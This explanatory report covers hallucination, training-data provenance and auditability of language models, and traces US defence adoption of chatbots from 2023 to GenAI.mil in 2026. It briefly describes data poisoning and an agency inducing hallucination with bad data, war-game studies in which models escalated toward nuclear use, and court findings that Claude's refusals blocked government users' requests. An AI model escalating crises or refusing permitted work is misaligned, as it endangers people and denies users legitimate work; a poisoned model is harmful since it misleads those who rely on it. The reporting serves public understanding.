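# Hallucination, training-data provenance and trustworthiness requirements for language models in government and defence

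## What do hallucination, provenance and auditability mean?

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network, a program made of many adjustable numbers. Developers train it to predict text, then train it further to answer questions and follow instructions. ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok all run on LLMs. Their developers build these general-purpose models for any user and any task, whereas an agency might commission a model for one job. Government offices can use them to summarise files, draft letters and search for rules. But a model will sometimes give a false answer in the same confident prose as a true one, and the reader usually cannot see where either came from. US defence officials rejected ChatGPT for both reasons in 2023, but by late 2026 their department was offering it to some three million staff. Arguments about whether that is wise depend on a few terms that people use loosely,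 and these are easier to define once one knows how developers make a model.

### How developers make a language model

Developers begin with a training corpus, the body of text a model learns from. Programs called crawlers collect much of it from websites. Few companies describe this step in detail, but the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, published its Olmo 3 models together with all their data. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that the team started with 252.6 billion documents from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Filters removed spam and adult sites, very short and very long pages, pages full of symbols or repeated phrases, and pages not in English, which left 38.8 billion. Removing exact copies, near-copies and boilerplate left 9.7 billion. A small classifier then scored each page for quality, and the team dropped low scorers and repeated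 the best pages up to seven times. The final mix had nearly six trillion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). About three quarters came from web pages. Academic papers and computer code made up most of the rest, and Wikipedia and its sister site Wikibooks supplied 0.04% of the mix.

None of these filters checks whether a page is true. The quality classifier was trained on samples of good text, including chatbot conversations and plain-language explanations, so it gives high scores to similar pages, and a clearly written page that repeats a myth can pass.

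Commercial developers draw on more kinds of sources. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) reports more than ten trillion tokens of text for its model Claude Opus 5. It lists Common Crawl, pages from Anthropic's own crawler, licensed datasets, chats from users who allow their use, text generated by other AI models, and physical texts the company acquired.

Pre-training comes next. The network receives a stretch of text and produces a probability for every token that might follow. An algorithm then computes a penalty of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gave to the token that actually followed. The penalty is zero when *p* is 1 and grows without limit as *p* approaches 0. To reduce the penalty slightly, the algorithm adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that set the strength of the connections between its units. Over trillions of tokens, the network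 learns grammar, style and many facts. For the largest Olmo 3 model, which has 32 billion weights, pre-training took about 47 days on up to 1,024 processors. Because the penalty measures agreement with the text, it measures agreement with the facts only to the extent that the text is correct.

Pre-training produces a base model, which only continues text. Given a question, it may produce more questions, because the web contains many lists of questions. Developers therefore train it further, first on worked examples of good answers and then by two methods that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, describes. In one, people judge the model's answers, and training makes the kind they prefer more likely. In the other, the model attempts tasks that a program can grade, such as a sum or a piece of code, and training strengthens whatever led to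 a pass. Automatic grading needs a right answer to check against. Much office work, such as judging whether a summary is fair or whether a rule applies, has no such answer on file, so developers have to rely on human preference, although a person can easily prefer a confident answer without noticing that it is wrong.

An office usually buys a system, meaning one or more models plus the software around them, rather than a model alone. In an example from the *International AI Safety Report*, GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, content filters and web access. Measurements of a model may not hold for the system that uses it, and vice versa.

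### What the model keeps

After training, a model retains only its weights, and the corpus stays on the developer's computers. The largest Olmo 3 model trained on roughly 170 tokens for every weight, so its weights cannot be a copy of the text. They hold patterns, along with some passages that the model can reproduce word for word. The generative AI profile of the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists this "data memorization" as a privacy risk. But no index connects a weight to a web page, so a model working from its weights alone cannot retrieve the source of a doubtful figure the way a clerk can pull a file.

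Anyone with access to a model's training corpus can search it for text that matches the model's output. The Allen Institute's release makes this possible for Olmo 3. A match shows only that the claim was in the corpus, not that the matching page produced the answer. *NanoKnow* (2026) describes finding where a model learned something as an open research question.

Asking the model where it got an answer does not help much either, because its reply is also generated text. *Context or Knowledge* (2026) calls such a reply a "source report" and considers how a model might produce one when the user has supplied a document. The model might process the document again. It might check the answer against what is stored in its weights, in which case the report is a judgement of plausibility, not a record of the source. Or it might draw on traces left in its temporary memory while it was answering. Even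 a correct report only distinguishes the document from the weights, and cannot identify one web page among billions.

The usual remedy is to keep the source documents outside the model and use retrieval, which means finding relevant documents when someone asks a question and giving them to the model to answer from. An agency can retrieve from its own manuals, and staff can then check the model's answers against them.

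### Hallucination

A hallucination is a fluent statement, presented as fact, that is false or has no support in the sources given. This definition follows *Large Language Models Hallucination*, a survey of the field by Alansari and Luqman (2025), and it contains two tests. The first is whether the statement is true, and the second is whether the documents given to the model support it. Researchers call these factuality and faithfulness, the terms used in *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Cossio, 2025). A statement can pass one test and fail the other. Alansari and Luqman imagine an answer that correctly names the author of *Pride and Prejudice* and adds that she finished the manuscript in 1797, which may well be right but is not in the reference text. A true but unsupported detail would not matter in a quiz, but it is a serious fault in a summary of a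 witness statement.

Hallucinations also differ in where they come from. An imitative falsehood repeats a false claim present in the training corpus. For example, a training officer might ask for a slide on giving briefings, and the model might write "93% of communication is non-verbal". That figure is a misreading of some small experiments from the 1960s, and management websites have repeated it for decades. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021), which introduced the term, defines an imitative falsehood as a false answer that is highly likely given the text the model trained on, so the error results from successful training.

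The following sections use "confabulation" narrowly, to mean a hallucination that the model invents and that no source contains. For example, a records officer might ask how long to keep visitor logs, and the model might reply that Regulation 14-307(b) requires six years. The number has the right format and the period sounds reasonable, but the regulation does not exist. Lin and colleagues give a simpler example from arithmetic. When asked for 1241 × 123, the older model GPT-3 answered 14812, but the product is 152,643. They attribute such errors to imperfect learning of the training text. Models still invent things when that text is accurate, for statistical reasons that need a separate explanation.

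Cleaning the training corpus should reduce imitative falsehoods, but it would do little to stop a model from inventing a regulation that appears nowhere in the corpus. The two kinds of error look identical to a user, and telling them apart for certain requires searching the corpus, which most vendors do not release.

Someone may also have put a false claim in the corpus deliberately. Data poisoning means planting text in a training corpus to change what a model says or does. The resulting error can look like any other imitative falsehood, but an adversary chose it and may also have chosen the topic on which the model will fail.

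Official documents use some of these words differently. NIST applies "confabulation" to all confidently presented false content, and also to output that strays from the prompt or contradicts something the model produced earlier in the same exchange. The 93% slide and the phantom regulation would both qualify. A "confabulation rate" in NIST's text may therefore be a "hallucination rate" in the research literature.

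NIST avoids "hallucination" as its main term partly because, according to a footnote, some commenters objected that the word attributes human characteristics to a machine. In psychology a hallucination is a false perception, and an LLM that produces a wrong date has not perceived anything. *The Troubling Emergence of Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Rawte, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2023) mentions that the computer scientist Christopher Manning dislikes the term and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus prefers "confabulation", but it keeps "hallucination". "Confabulation" does not clearly avoid the objection, since doctors coined it for patients who fill gaps in memory with invented events, and "hallucination" remains in use mostly because it is widely recognised.

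A model can also abstain, which means declining to answer or saying that it does not know. Lin and colleagues count an abstention as truthful because it asserts nothing false. They accept that a model replying "No comment" to every question would therefore be perfectly truthful, so they also score informativeness. Any single accuracy figure depends on how abstentions are counted, which cannot be seen from the figure alone.

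Sensible abstention depends on calibration, the match between how confident a model is and how often it is right. When a well-calibrated model attaches 80% confidence to its answers, about 80% of them are correct. This confidence is a number that the model may print or engineers may compute from its token probabilities, and it can't be judged from how assured an answer sounds. With good calibration, an office could set a confidence threshold and send every answer below it to a person. However, Alansari and Luqman note that methods that look for uncertainty often miss cases where a model is highly confident and wrong.

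### Provenance and auditability

"Provenance" has two meanings in this field, and a vendor can satisfy one while a buyer is asking about the other. Training-data provenance is the record of where training text came from, who made it, under what terms, and how it was altered. It covers the whole corpus and, if it exists, does so before anyone asks the model a question. These records vary widely in detail. Ettinger and colleagues released the documents themselves, while Anthropic names categories of source and a few examples.

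Output provenance is the link from an individual statement in a model's answer to the document that supports it. *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation*, a survey of 134 papers by Schreieder, Schopf and Färber (2025), distinguishes systems that retrieve documents before writing from systems that write first and look for supporting documents afterwards. In a system that writes first, a citation can support a sentence without being its source. The link may lead to a whole document, a paragraph or a single sentence, and a reference to a 300-page manual is not much use to a reader who has only ten minutes. Schreieder and colleagues also point out that ordinary retrieval does not produce citations by itself, so a developer has to add them.

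Documenting a model's entire training corpus does not provide sources for its individual answers. Conversely, an assistant that quotes the right paragraph of a travel policy may run on a model whose training corpus nobody outside the developer has seen. This hardly matters for the travel policy, but it matters more when an answer depends on judgement or background knowledge that no retrieved page contains, because the model then relies on what it learned in training.

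Auditability is the ability of someone other than the vendor to reconstruct and check how a system produced an output. Provenance of both sorts helps, but an auditor also needs the exact version of the model, the instructions it ran under, the user's question, the documents that retrieval supplied, the original answer, and any changes staff made before it went out. Asking the question again is a poor substitute for these records, because developers update their systems after release and, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes, models can produce inconsistent outputs even from identical inputs. A model's own account of its reasoning cannot replace the records either, because NIST warns that the logic and citations offered in support of an answer may also be confabulated.

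### Accuracy, security and accountability

People who call an AI system "trustworthy" may mean that its answers are correct, that outsiders cannot break into it, or that somebody can explain and answer for what it does. NIST treats these as separate characteristics, which it calls "valid and reliable", "secure and resilient" and "accountable and transparent". Of the three, it links only "valid and reliable" to confabulation.

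These meanings are most easily confused in procurement, because certificates exist for security but mostly not for the other properties. Impact Level 5 is a US defence security accreditation for cloud systems that hold controlled unclassified information, which is not secret but which the government must still protect. The accreditation covers how well a system guards what staff put into it, not whether the regulations it cites exist. An accredited system can still give an authorised user the invented Regulation 14-307(b) with every security control working as intended.

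These properties can affect one another. Data poisoning is a security breach that reduces accuracy. Accountability also makes accuracy easier to improve, because an office has to record its errors before it can count them. Still, a system may be accurate but impossible to audit, or regularly wrong despite keeping complete logs.

Private firms can often decide for themselves how much unreliable or untraceable model output to tolerate, but public bodies have less freedom to do so. When a benefits office refuses a claim, the claimant can in many countries demand the reasons and challenge them at a tribunal, which cannot examine reasons that exist only in a model's weights. Archive and freedom-of-information laws commonly require agencies to keep the records behind a decision, and these may now include chatbot conversations that staff did not save. The people affected mostly cannot go elsewhere,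 since there is one tax authority and one immigration service. In the armed forces, an invented detail in a briefing may influence where people are sent and whom they fire on, and the commander is responsible for the order even if software drafted the briefing.

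## Why did defence officials refuse ChatGPT in 2023 and adopt it in 2026?

In June 2023 Maynard Holliday, the US Defense Department's deputy chief technology officer for critical technologies, told a conference that the department would not use ChatGPT "in its present instantiation". On 31 August 2026 the department, which the administration now calls the Department of War, opened a version of ChatGPT to its whole workforce. Holliday was turning down a public product, while the department later bought a separate, secured version for paperwork. The secured version addresses only some of the reasons officials had given for the refusal.

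### The objections

Holliday said the department would still use language models, but ones "based on our data", according to Defense One's *The Pentagon’s Ambitious AI Plans Look Less and Less Like ChatGPT*. They would be trained on Defense Department text and run on computers the department controlled, so that staff could encrypt the traffic and analyse the output. He added that commanders would not trust a tool unless they understood how its makers had trained it and on what data. He recalled a 2015 study of autonomous systems by the Defense Science Board, which advises the department. Senior commanders told the board that the technology might be "game changing" but that they would not use it unless they could trust it.

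Those commanders were asking for trust in general, and inspecting the training data is only one way to build it. The same article describes exercises at US Central Command in which troops tested new software, told the developers what was wrong with it and soon tested it again. A unit could come to rely on a tool for a particular job this way without seeing its training data.

Defense One blamed the web for ChatGPT's errors, combining two separate objections. The web contains many false claims, which a model may repeat, and OpenAI had not disclosed which websites it used, so nobody outside the company could say which false claims were in the training data. Training a model on the department's own documents would have partly addressed both objections, but it would have done less to prevent the kind of error that two retired generals found when they looked themselves up.

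In the spring of 2023, two former heads of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, Jack Shanahan and Michael Groen, reviewed ChatGPT's descriptions of them for the Breaking Defense article *Pentagon should experiment with AIs like ChatGPT — but don’t trust them yet*. ChatGPT correctly described Shanahan as a retired Air Force officer who had run the centre. But it wrongly listed him as an Air Force Academy graduate, a fighter pilot and an adviser to the AI company DeepMind, and it got almost every date wrong. A newer version invented two children for him. Both men's official biographies were on the open web, and asking the same question twice produced different errors. A model that had picked up false information from a web page would more likely repeat the same mistake, so these look like confabulations in the narrow sense. Groen guessed that the model had blended him with other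 Marines called Michael. The errors about Shanahan attending the academy and flying fighter jets fit that guess, because both are common in the careers of Air Force officers.

Shanahan called hallucination "a showstopper for intelligence", but in the short term he worried more that the government was doing too little with these tools. He thought personnel, budget and logistics offices were sensible places to start. Groen, who was more cautious, wanted the department to install narrower AI first, for jobs such as managing inventories, and to add general chatbots once that was in place.

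Craig Martell, then the department's chief digital and AI officer, set a stricter standard at the DEF CON hacker conference in August 2023. He warned against military use of language models without effective ways to validate their output, as The Decoder reported in *Top Pentagon official warns against use of generative AI in military*. He argued that people mistake fluency for reasoning and that checking a model's text by hand takes a lot of mental effort, so he wanted output checked automatically before anyone used it. He also wanted "acceptability conditions", meaning an agreed standard for each kind of use, like those for self-driving cars. Writing such conditions requires knowing how the models fail, so he asked the hackers to find out.

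Martell had not changed his mind by March 2024, when he testified to a House subcommittee. "Hallucination hasn't gone away yet", he said, according to Washington Technology's *Pentagon’s outgoing AI chief warns Congress on safety, accuracy risks* (2024), and he noted that some research suggested it never would. He was mainly concerned about output that is difficult to validate. This standard depends on how long the output takes to check as well as on the error rate. An officer can check a draft travel form against a ticket in a minute. But to check a two-page summary of forty intelligence reports, the officer may have to read all forty, in which case the summary has saved no time.

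Some officials worried that even a model that worked well could expose defence data. Staff who typed plans into a public chatbot might be giving them to the vendor as training text. Winston Beauchamp, the Air Force department's deputy chief information officer, said "You're essentially contributing to the corpus", in remarks that Breaking Defense reported in 2024. In the same article, Stephen Wallace, chief technology officer of the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), described products that sat in a government cloud but passed every question to a commercial model outside it. He also feared that someone might steal a model trained on the Defense Department's most critical data, which could let an adversary recover the data from the model.

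Besides extracting data from a model, an adversary could deliberately feed it bad data. Wallace said his agency had quickly made a model hallucinate by doing so. The Navy's chief information officer, Jane Overslaugh Rathbun, concluded that commercial models had "inherent security vulnerabilities" and did not recommend them for operational use, according to Axios' *AI hits trust hurdles with U.S. military* (2024). The Space Force had paused its use of generative AI altogether in September 2023.

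### War games

Another reason was that nobody knew how these models would perform in military work. In July 2023, a month after Holliday spoke, Bloomberg reported that the department was testing five language models on military planning in a simulated conflict. Rivera, Lamparth, Schneider and colleagues cite that report among their reasons for writing *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), the best-known study of how models behave in a crisis.

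The researchers had five off-the-shelf models play a simulated 14-day crisis, responding to one another by choosing from 27 set actions that ranged from negotiating to starting a conflict. According to the summary in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025), all five models were prone to sudden escalation, even to nuclear weapons, and tended to build up arms. None de-escalated over the course of a simulation, and the researchers found no pattern for predicting when a model would escalate.

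Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs war-gaming at Stanford's Hoover Institution, and the AI researcher Max Lamparth wrote in a 2024 *Foreign Affairs* essay, quoted by Axios, that it is "practically impossible" to train an LLM only on vetted, high-quality data. If they are right, Holliday's plan could not have worked in its strict form. The Olmo 3 corpus, for example, has nearly six trillion tokens, which is too much text for any office to read and approve.

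However, the games do not show that bad data caused the escalation. Escalation is a different fault from hallucination because a model could get every fact about a crisis right and still recommend a strike, so more accurate training text might not prevent it. *Managing Escalation* suggests reasons to doubt a model's judgement in a crisis. Leaders who are bargaining often have to see the matter as their opponents do, or slow things down until tempers cool, and a system valued for its speed may not help with either.

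A model's escalation is also hard to interpret without knowing what people would have done. For *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Lamparth, Schneider and colleagues therefore designed a game about a US–China crisis in the Taiwan Strait and compared human experts with simulated players. They recall that when the US military once tried replacing human players with older computer models, play became more "rational" and nuclear use became more common.

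The models in the first study are now obsolete, and researchers have moved on to newer ones. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) put frontier models, the most capable then available, into simulated nuclear crises and reports that they reasoned in sophisticated ways. Sophisticated reasoning does not guarantee restraint, and the models' behaviour depends heavily on the wording of the game. In one scenario, the prompt warns that defeat would mean the end of the player's government and the imprisonment or execution of its leaders, and adds that "all options must be considered". A model that escalates after reading this is partly following its prompt. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) tests frontier models on proliferation and arms control as well as escalation.

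All this matters a great deal for a model that advises commanders or acts on their behalf, the two uses that *Escalation Risks* distinguishes. The department began by using models to fill in forms, where it matters much less.

### The case for buying a commercial model

Holliday had spoken of models trained on the department's data, but by early 2024 the people studying the question doubted that the department should build its own. Navy Captain M. Xavier Lugo led Task Force Lima, which the department had set up in August 2023 to study generative AI. He told an audience that large models were "fricking expensive to build" and that he could not justify spending the money when he was not sure the department needed one, though he said it might have to build one some day. John Beieler, who oversaw science and technology at the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, agreed. He said in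 the same Breaking Defense article that the intelligence agencies should take models already trained on the broad internet and adjust them where the agencies had unusual data of their own.

The plan was to run a self-contained copy of a commercial model on an isolated network and use retrieval to supply it with trusted documents. Beieler wanted answers based on actual intelligence reporting, because a model with too little information "will try very hard to make something up". Isolation would deal with the leaks, and retrieval was supposed to reduce the errors, although how much an agency's own documents reduce hallucination has to be measured.

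Officials still talked about using "our data", which obscured the change from Holliday's plan. In 2023 the phrase meant the text a model learned from, but a year later it increasingly meant the documents a model received along with a question. The model itself was an ordinary commercial one, trained on web text the department had not chosen. The department saw no good reason to pay for a model trained on text it had chosen, though nobody had shown that commanders no longer needed to know what was in the training data.

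The *Task Force Lima Executive Summary*, which the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) released in December 2024, recommended that the department buy commercial products and spend its own research money only where these fell short of military needs. The task force listed hallucinations, lack of explainability, security vulnerabilities and limited testing methods as remaining problems, and said that these should govern where the department used the technology. It said that leaders should deploy the technology only where it suited the job, and that users should understand its limits before relying on it for anything critical to safety or security. The task force also wanted testing teams inside pilot projects and plain-language guidance for users.

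The task force argued for moving faster partly on security grounds. Employees were likely to put sensitive text into public chatbots if the department gave them nothing better, so refusing to provide a chatbot could increase the leakage that the refusal was meant to prevent. The task force therefore recommended expanding NIPRGPT and CamoGPT, two secured experimental services, as an alternative.

US intelligence and defence agencies had been using Claude since 2024, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from a lawsuit between Anthropic and the department. *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, lists intelligence analysis and operational planning among Claude's uses. So agencies were using language models for intelligence work,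 the field where Shanahan had called hallucination a showstopper, well before most of the department's office staff had access to one.

### GenAI.mil

When the second Trump administration took office in January 2025, roughly 80,000 people in the department were using generative AI, according to James Mazol, a deputy undersecretary. He described the tools of that time as "homebrew, bespoke models" (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'*). During 2025 the department signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with OpenAI, xAI, Google and Anthropic. On 9 December it launched GenAI.mil, a portal for commercial models, starting with Google's Gemini.

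The launch was abrupt. A pop-up reading "I want YOU to use AI" appeared on office computers, and staff in at least one Army office wondered whether hackers had put it there, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access*. In a memo, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he expected every member of the department to log in, learn the tool and work it into their routine immediately. Martell had wanted proof that a model was fit for a task before anyone used it, but under Hegseth's memo staff would find out by using it.

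More than a million people had tried the portal by February 2026. *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* (Constantin, 2026) put the number of "daily" users in June at 1.5 million. That is probably too high, because in September Mazol counted only about half a million people who used the portal more or less every day, out of 1.7 million who had ever used it. Two days after Mazol spoke, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) reported that higher figure from the department's top AI official. The two September figures conflict, since a single week cannot have more users than the portal has ever had. Mazol's 1.7 million may have been out of date, because the department had already published it in August. On either count, more than half of the department's three million people had used the portal within ten months.

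*Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports* (Hale, June 2026) describes officials using GenAI.mil to produce reports to legislators, and quotes the advice "Use GenAI.mil, do the best you can". Members of Congress rely on such reports to oversee the department, and they usually have no quick way to check a figure that the department supplies. This is a hard case by Martell's standard, because someone in the department has to trace each statement back to a record, which offsets some of the time saved by having a model write the draft.

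ChatGPT took longer to reach the portal. The department announced its addition in February 2026, and *Pentagon adding ChatGPT to its enterprise generative AI platform* (Harper, 2026) observed that the press release did not address data leakage or factual inaccuracy. Engineers then spent months preparing a version for controlled unclassified information. A former official told Nextgov, for *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026), that DISA builds the computing environment while the National Security Agency looks for ways an attacker might get in or the model might get out.

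The product, ChatGPT Mil, went live on 31 August 2026 together with a government version of xAI's Grok. The Department of War announced that ChatGPT Mil would support "document-heavy unclassified work", including planning, policy, logistics and administration. People at OpenAI suggested using it to fill in travel forms, draft transport requirements and reconcile supply updates. These tasks are close to the back-office jobs Shanahan proposed in 2023. Officials told Nextgov that neither the department nor OpenAI wants the portal's models used in combat. To this extent, the department followed the cautious advice of 2023.

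Mazol said that the department would also put frontier models on its secret and top-secret networks and into special access programmes, which have even tighter restrictions. The argument that the tool only does paperwork will be weaker once it is available to people whose documents contain intelligence.

### What became of the objections

The department has largely met the objection about leaks. ChatGPT Mil runs in an environment separate from the commercial service. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that users' data stay there and that OpenAI does not train its models on them, which answers Beauchamp's complaint. Another problem, which Task Force Lima called "classification by aggregation", may remain. Several unclassified facts can reveal a secret when combined, and people use these models to combine facts. A user could ask an innocent question about fuel deliveries and receive a summary that ought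 to be classified.

The accreditation behind the launch, Impact Level 5, covers how data is handled, not how accurate the answers are. Vincent (2026) reports in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* that ChatGPT Mil, Grok and Gemini have all cleared it. They hold the same accreditation whatever their error rates, and staff who see "accredited" on the portal could easily assume that it covers accuracy too.

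It is less clear whether the department has dealt with the risk of attack. The work by DISA and the National Security Agency addresses intruders and improves on sending questions to a public website. But an adversary can poison training data years earlier by planting a page that a vendor's crawler collects. A secure environment does not remove what the model learned from that page, and nothing in Nextgov's account of the testing suggests that anyone inspected the training corpus.

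The department has set aside the objection about unknown training data. Holliday had said that commanders would need to know what data a model was trained on before they could trust it, but the announcement of ChatGPT Mil does not mention training data. According to the District Court, the department conceded in its lawsuit with Anthropic that Claude was no riskier to national security than any other "black box" model, which amounts to admitting that it buys such models.

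False claims from the web also remain a problem, because commercial models still learn from web pages. Staff can now upload files for the model to use, which should help when the answer is in the file. Otherwise, the model relies on its training. The makers have had three years to reduce such errors, and current models are much better than the one that invented Shanahan's children. But the department did not give this improvement as its reason for adopting them, and its release contains no accuracy figures.

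The department does test performance. According to the court order, before a new Claude model went into use, the department and cloud companies gave it prompts imitating real work and compared its behaviour with baselines and human responses. Anthropic did not run or supervise these evaluations. If other vendors' models go through the same process, this meets much of what Martell asked for. He also wanted published conditions for each use and automatic checks on the output, but the launch announcement describes neither. A test before deployment can show that a model usually summarises well, but a logistics officer can't use it to tell whether a particular summary is bad.

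### Are the models reliable enough for autonomous weapons?

The department and Anthropic also disagreed about reliability in 2026, over a use with much higher stakes. Anthropic's contract terms barred the use of Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans. The company objected to the surveillance mostly on grounds of rights, and to the weapons mainly on grounds of performance. Amodei accepted that fully autonomous weapons, which select and engage targets with no human involved, might one day be critical to national defence. But he wrote that today's frontier systems were "simply not reliable enough" to power them and lacked the judgement of trained troops. He offered to work with the department on improving their reliability, and said it had not accepted. His warning carries some weight because he had a commercial reason to say the opposite. However, in his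 statement he gave no error rate and did not specify how reliable a model would have to be.

The department mainly argued that officers should judge whether a weapon is fit for use, as they do with any other equipment, and that a supplier should have no veto. It wanted Anthropic to let the military use its models "for any lawful purpose", as Fortune reported in *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex* (2026). According to the court order, Hegseth told the company that its concerns were "understandable" but that other vendors had never raised them. When Anthropic refused the department's terms, he designated it a supply chain risk, a label that excludes a firm from sensitive defence systems.

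The department also argued that a model with its maker's restrictions built in would be less reliable, because it might refuse an instruction during an operation, leaving a soldier who depended on it no better off than if it had made a mistake. An undersecretary, Emil Michael, added that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during fighting. The District Court found no support for Michael's concern. Neither side disputed that a deployed model is static and that the company cannot access it, change it or shut it down.

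Refusals, however, need no signal from a model's maker, because the model can learn to refuse during training. The federal appeals court in Washington noted that Claude's restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). The District Court discussed one such episode, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025, and attributed the refusals to the agency's use of the ordinary commercial version instead of the one made for national security work.

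The courts have so far disagreed about the designation. In August 2026 the District Court in San Francisco struck it down as unlawful retaliation for the company's views. On 25 September the appeals court upheld a parallel designation under a different law by two votes to one. The majority took seriously the "deeply sobering prospect" of over-constrained models shutting down and causing operations to fail, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The rulings concern procurement law and constitutional rights and do not settle whether a language model can choose a target reliably.

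On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

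## Do models repeat falsehoods from the web pages they are trained on?

Defense One cited a Washington Post investigation in its argument against web text. The investigation covered some 15 million websites in a corpus that developers had used to train models like ChatGPT. Researchers have tested the argument, and it holds much better for some kinds of error than for others.

### What a web corpus contains

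The Washington Post's reporters examined C4, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, which Google made by filtering a single snapshot of Common Crawl. Google did not offer the text for download, so the reporters used a copy that the Allen Institute had rebuilt. Two of them describe the work in Storybench's *How The Washington Post uncovered the sources*. The reporters first planned to categorize the 1,000 largest sites by hand, but these supplied only 8% of the tokens. The institute then gave them the full list of 15.7 million domains. A commercial database categorized about 10 million of these, and many of the rest were no longer online. The reporters also found their personal websites on the list.

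An office that vetted the 1,000 largest sites would cover about a twelfth of the training text, and millions of the other sites may no longer have any content to review.

Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) examined the text of C4 in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* and found that its largest single source was Google's patent site. More than a tenth of the patents from that site came from patent offices that require a language other than English, and Google uses machine translation for any patent that has no English text. Many of the older patents had also been scanned from paper by software that misspelled or dropped words. C4 therefore already contained a good deal of text that no person wrote, even though it was collected in 2019, before chatbots were common. It also contained about 34 million tokens from US military websites and 1.2 million from those of the British armed forces and Ministry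 of Defence. Models trained on C4 therefore learned from some defence text, but only from what the services chose to publish.

Pages that were accurate when written can also become out of date. Dodge and colleagues estimated from a sample that 92% of the pages dated from 2011 to 2019, with a long tail of older ones. A page that gave the right travel allowance in 2012 is now wrong, and a model that repeats the old figure is reproducing its training data accurately.

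A newer audit, *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026), searched for state media websites in FineWeb, a public corpus with more than 15 trillion tokens of English and a companion set in other languages. It defines state media as any outlet that a government owns, runs or heavily influences, which includes the BBC as well as Russia's RT. These outlets supplied 0.36% of English pages in 2013 and 0.19% in 2025. Of those pages, the share from outlets whose editorial line a government controls rose from 39% to 93%.

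Some of the rise comes from a change in labels. The researchers applied 2025 ratings to every year, and in 2025 the rating organisation moved the US Agency for Global Media, the parent of Voice of America, from "independent" to "controlled". Most of the rise remains with 2022 ratings, which show an increase from 33% to 82%. The sharpest jump began in late 2024, when independent publishers blocked the crawlers and the number of their pages collected fell several-fold, while controlled outlets mostly stayed open. Newspapers had good reasons to stop AI companies from taking their work, but blocking the crawlers left worse text for training.

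State media's share of pages is far larger in less widely written languages. It was 17.8% for Uyghur, 8.3% for Turkmen and 7.8% for Belarusian. A high share isn't always a bad sign, since one form of written Norwegian has 7.7%, all from independent public broadcasters. Still, an analyst who asks a model about Xinjiang in Uyghur is relying on a very different corpus from one who asks in English.

### Why a quality filter is not a truth filter

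Developers discard most of what they crawl. The rules for C4 dropped lines without closing punctuation, pages with fewer than five sentences, pages containing any word on a list of obscenities, and pages that a program was less than 99% sure were in English. Together with the other filters, they cut 1.4 trillion tokens to 156 billion. None of these rules tested accuracy, so a page claiming that vaccines contain microchips could pass them all. The obscenity list also removed a disproportionate number of pages in African American English and pages discussing gay and transgender people, regardless of their accuracy.

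Deduplication has more bearing on falsehood. Models train on every copy of a page, so a hoax that appears on 500 sites counts 500 times, and removing copies reduces its weight. But the software looks for shared wording, so if 500 bloggers retell a myth in their own words, all 500 pages stay. FineWeb's developers removed duplicates within each crawl but not between crawls, so an article that stayed online for years can appear repeatedly. Li and colleagues counted 118 million state media articles in the corpus; deduplicating across all crawls would have left 58 million. The Olmo 3 team built new tools to deduplicate its whole corpus.

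The last step is usually a quality classifier, which is easily mistaken for a check on accuracy. OpenAI trained the one for GPT-3 to distinguish Wikipedia, books and popular web articles from random web pages. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) rebuilt it from the published description and ran it on 9,900 articles from news outlets that fact-checkers rate as reliable and 7,700 from outlets they rate as unreliable. They found no significant difference in scores between the two groups, and with so many articles, a large difference would have been hard to miss. The ratings apply to outlets, and unreliable outlets also publish accurate articles, so the test does not show how the filter treats individual false claims. But it gives no reason to expect the filter to remove them.

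Subject and style did affect the score. Opinion pieces in school newspapers scored about 35 points higher on a 100-point scale when they were about Donald Trump and the presidential election than when they were about food, and using "I" or "you" lowered the score by about five points. Pulitzer-winning plays and poetry scored lower than amateur fan fiction.

Newer classifiers are small models trained to imitate a large model's ratings of sample pages for educational value, on a scale from 0 to 5. In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) had an LLM rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia, with instructions to keep the information the same. All three classifiers tested gave the rewritten pages higher scores, and between 5% and 7% of pages moved from rejection to acceptance. The rewriting may have changed some content, so these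 figures are rough. Still, encyclopaedic prose helps a page pass the filter, and people who want others to believe a false claim already have reason to write it that way.

The classifiers are still useful. According to *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025), their main value is in removing bad data in bulk, and small hand-picked sets make poor pre-training material because they lack variety. Keeping only the best pages would therefore leave too little text to train on before it removed all the errors.

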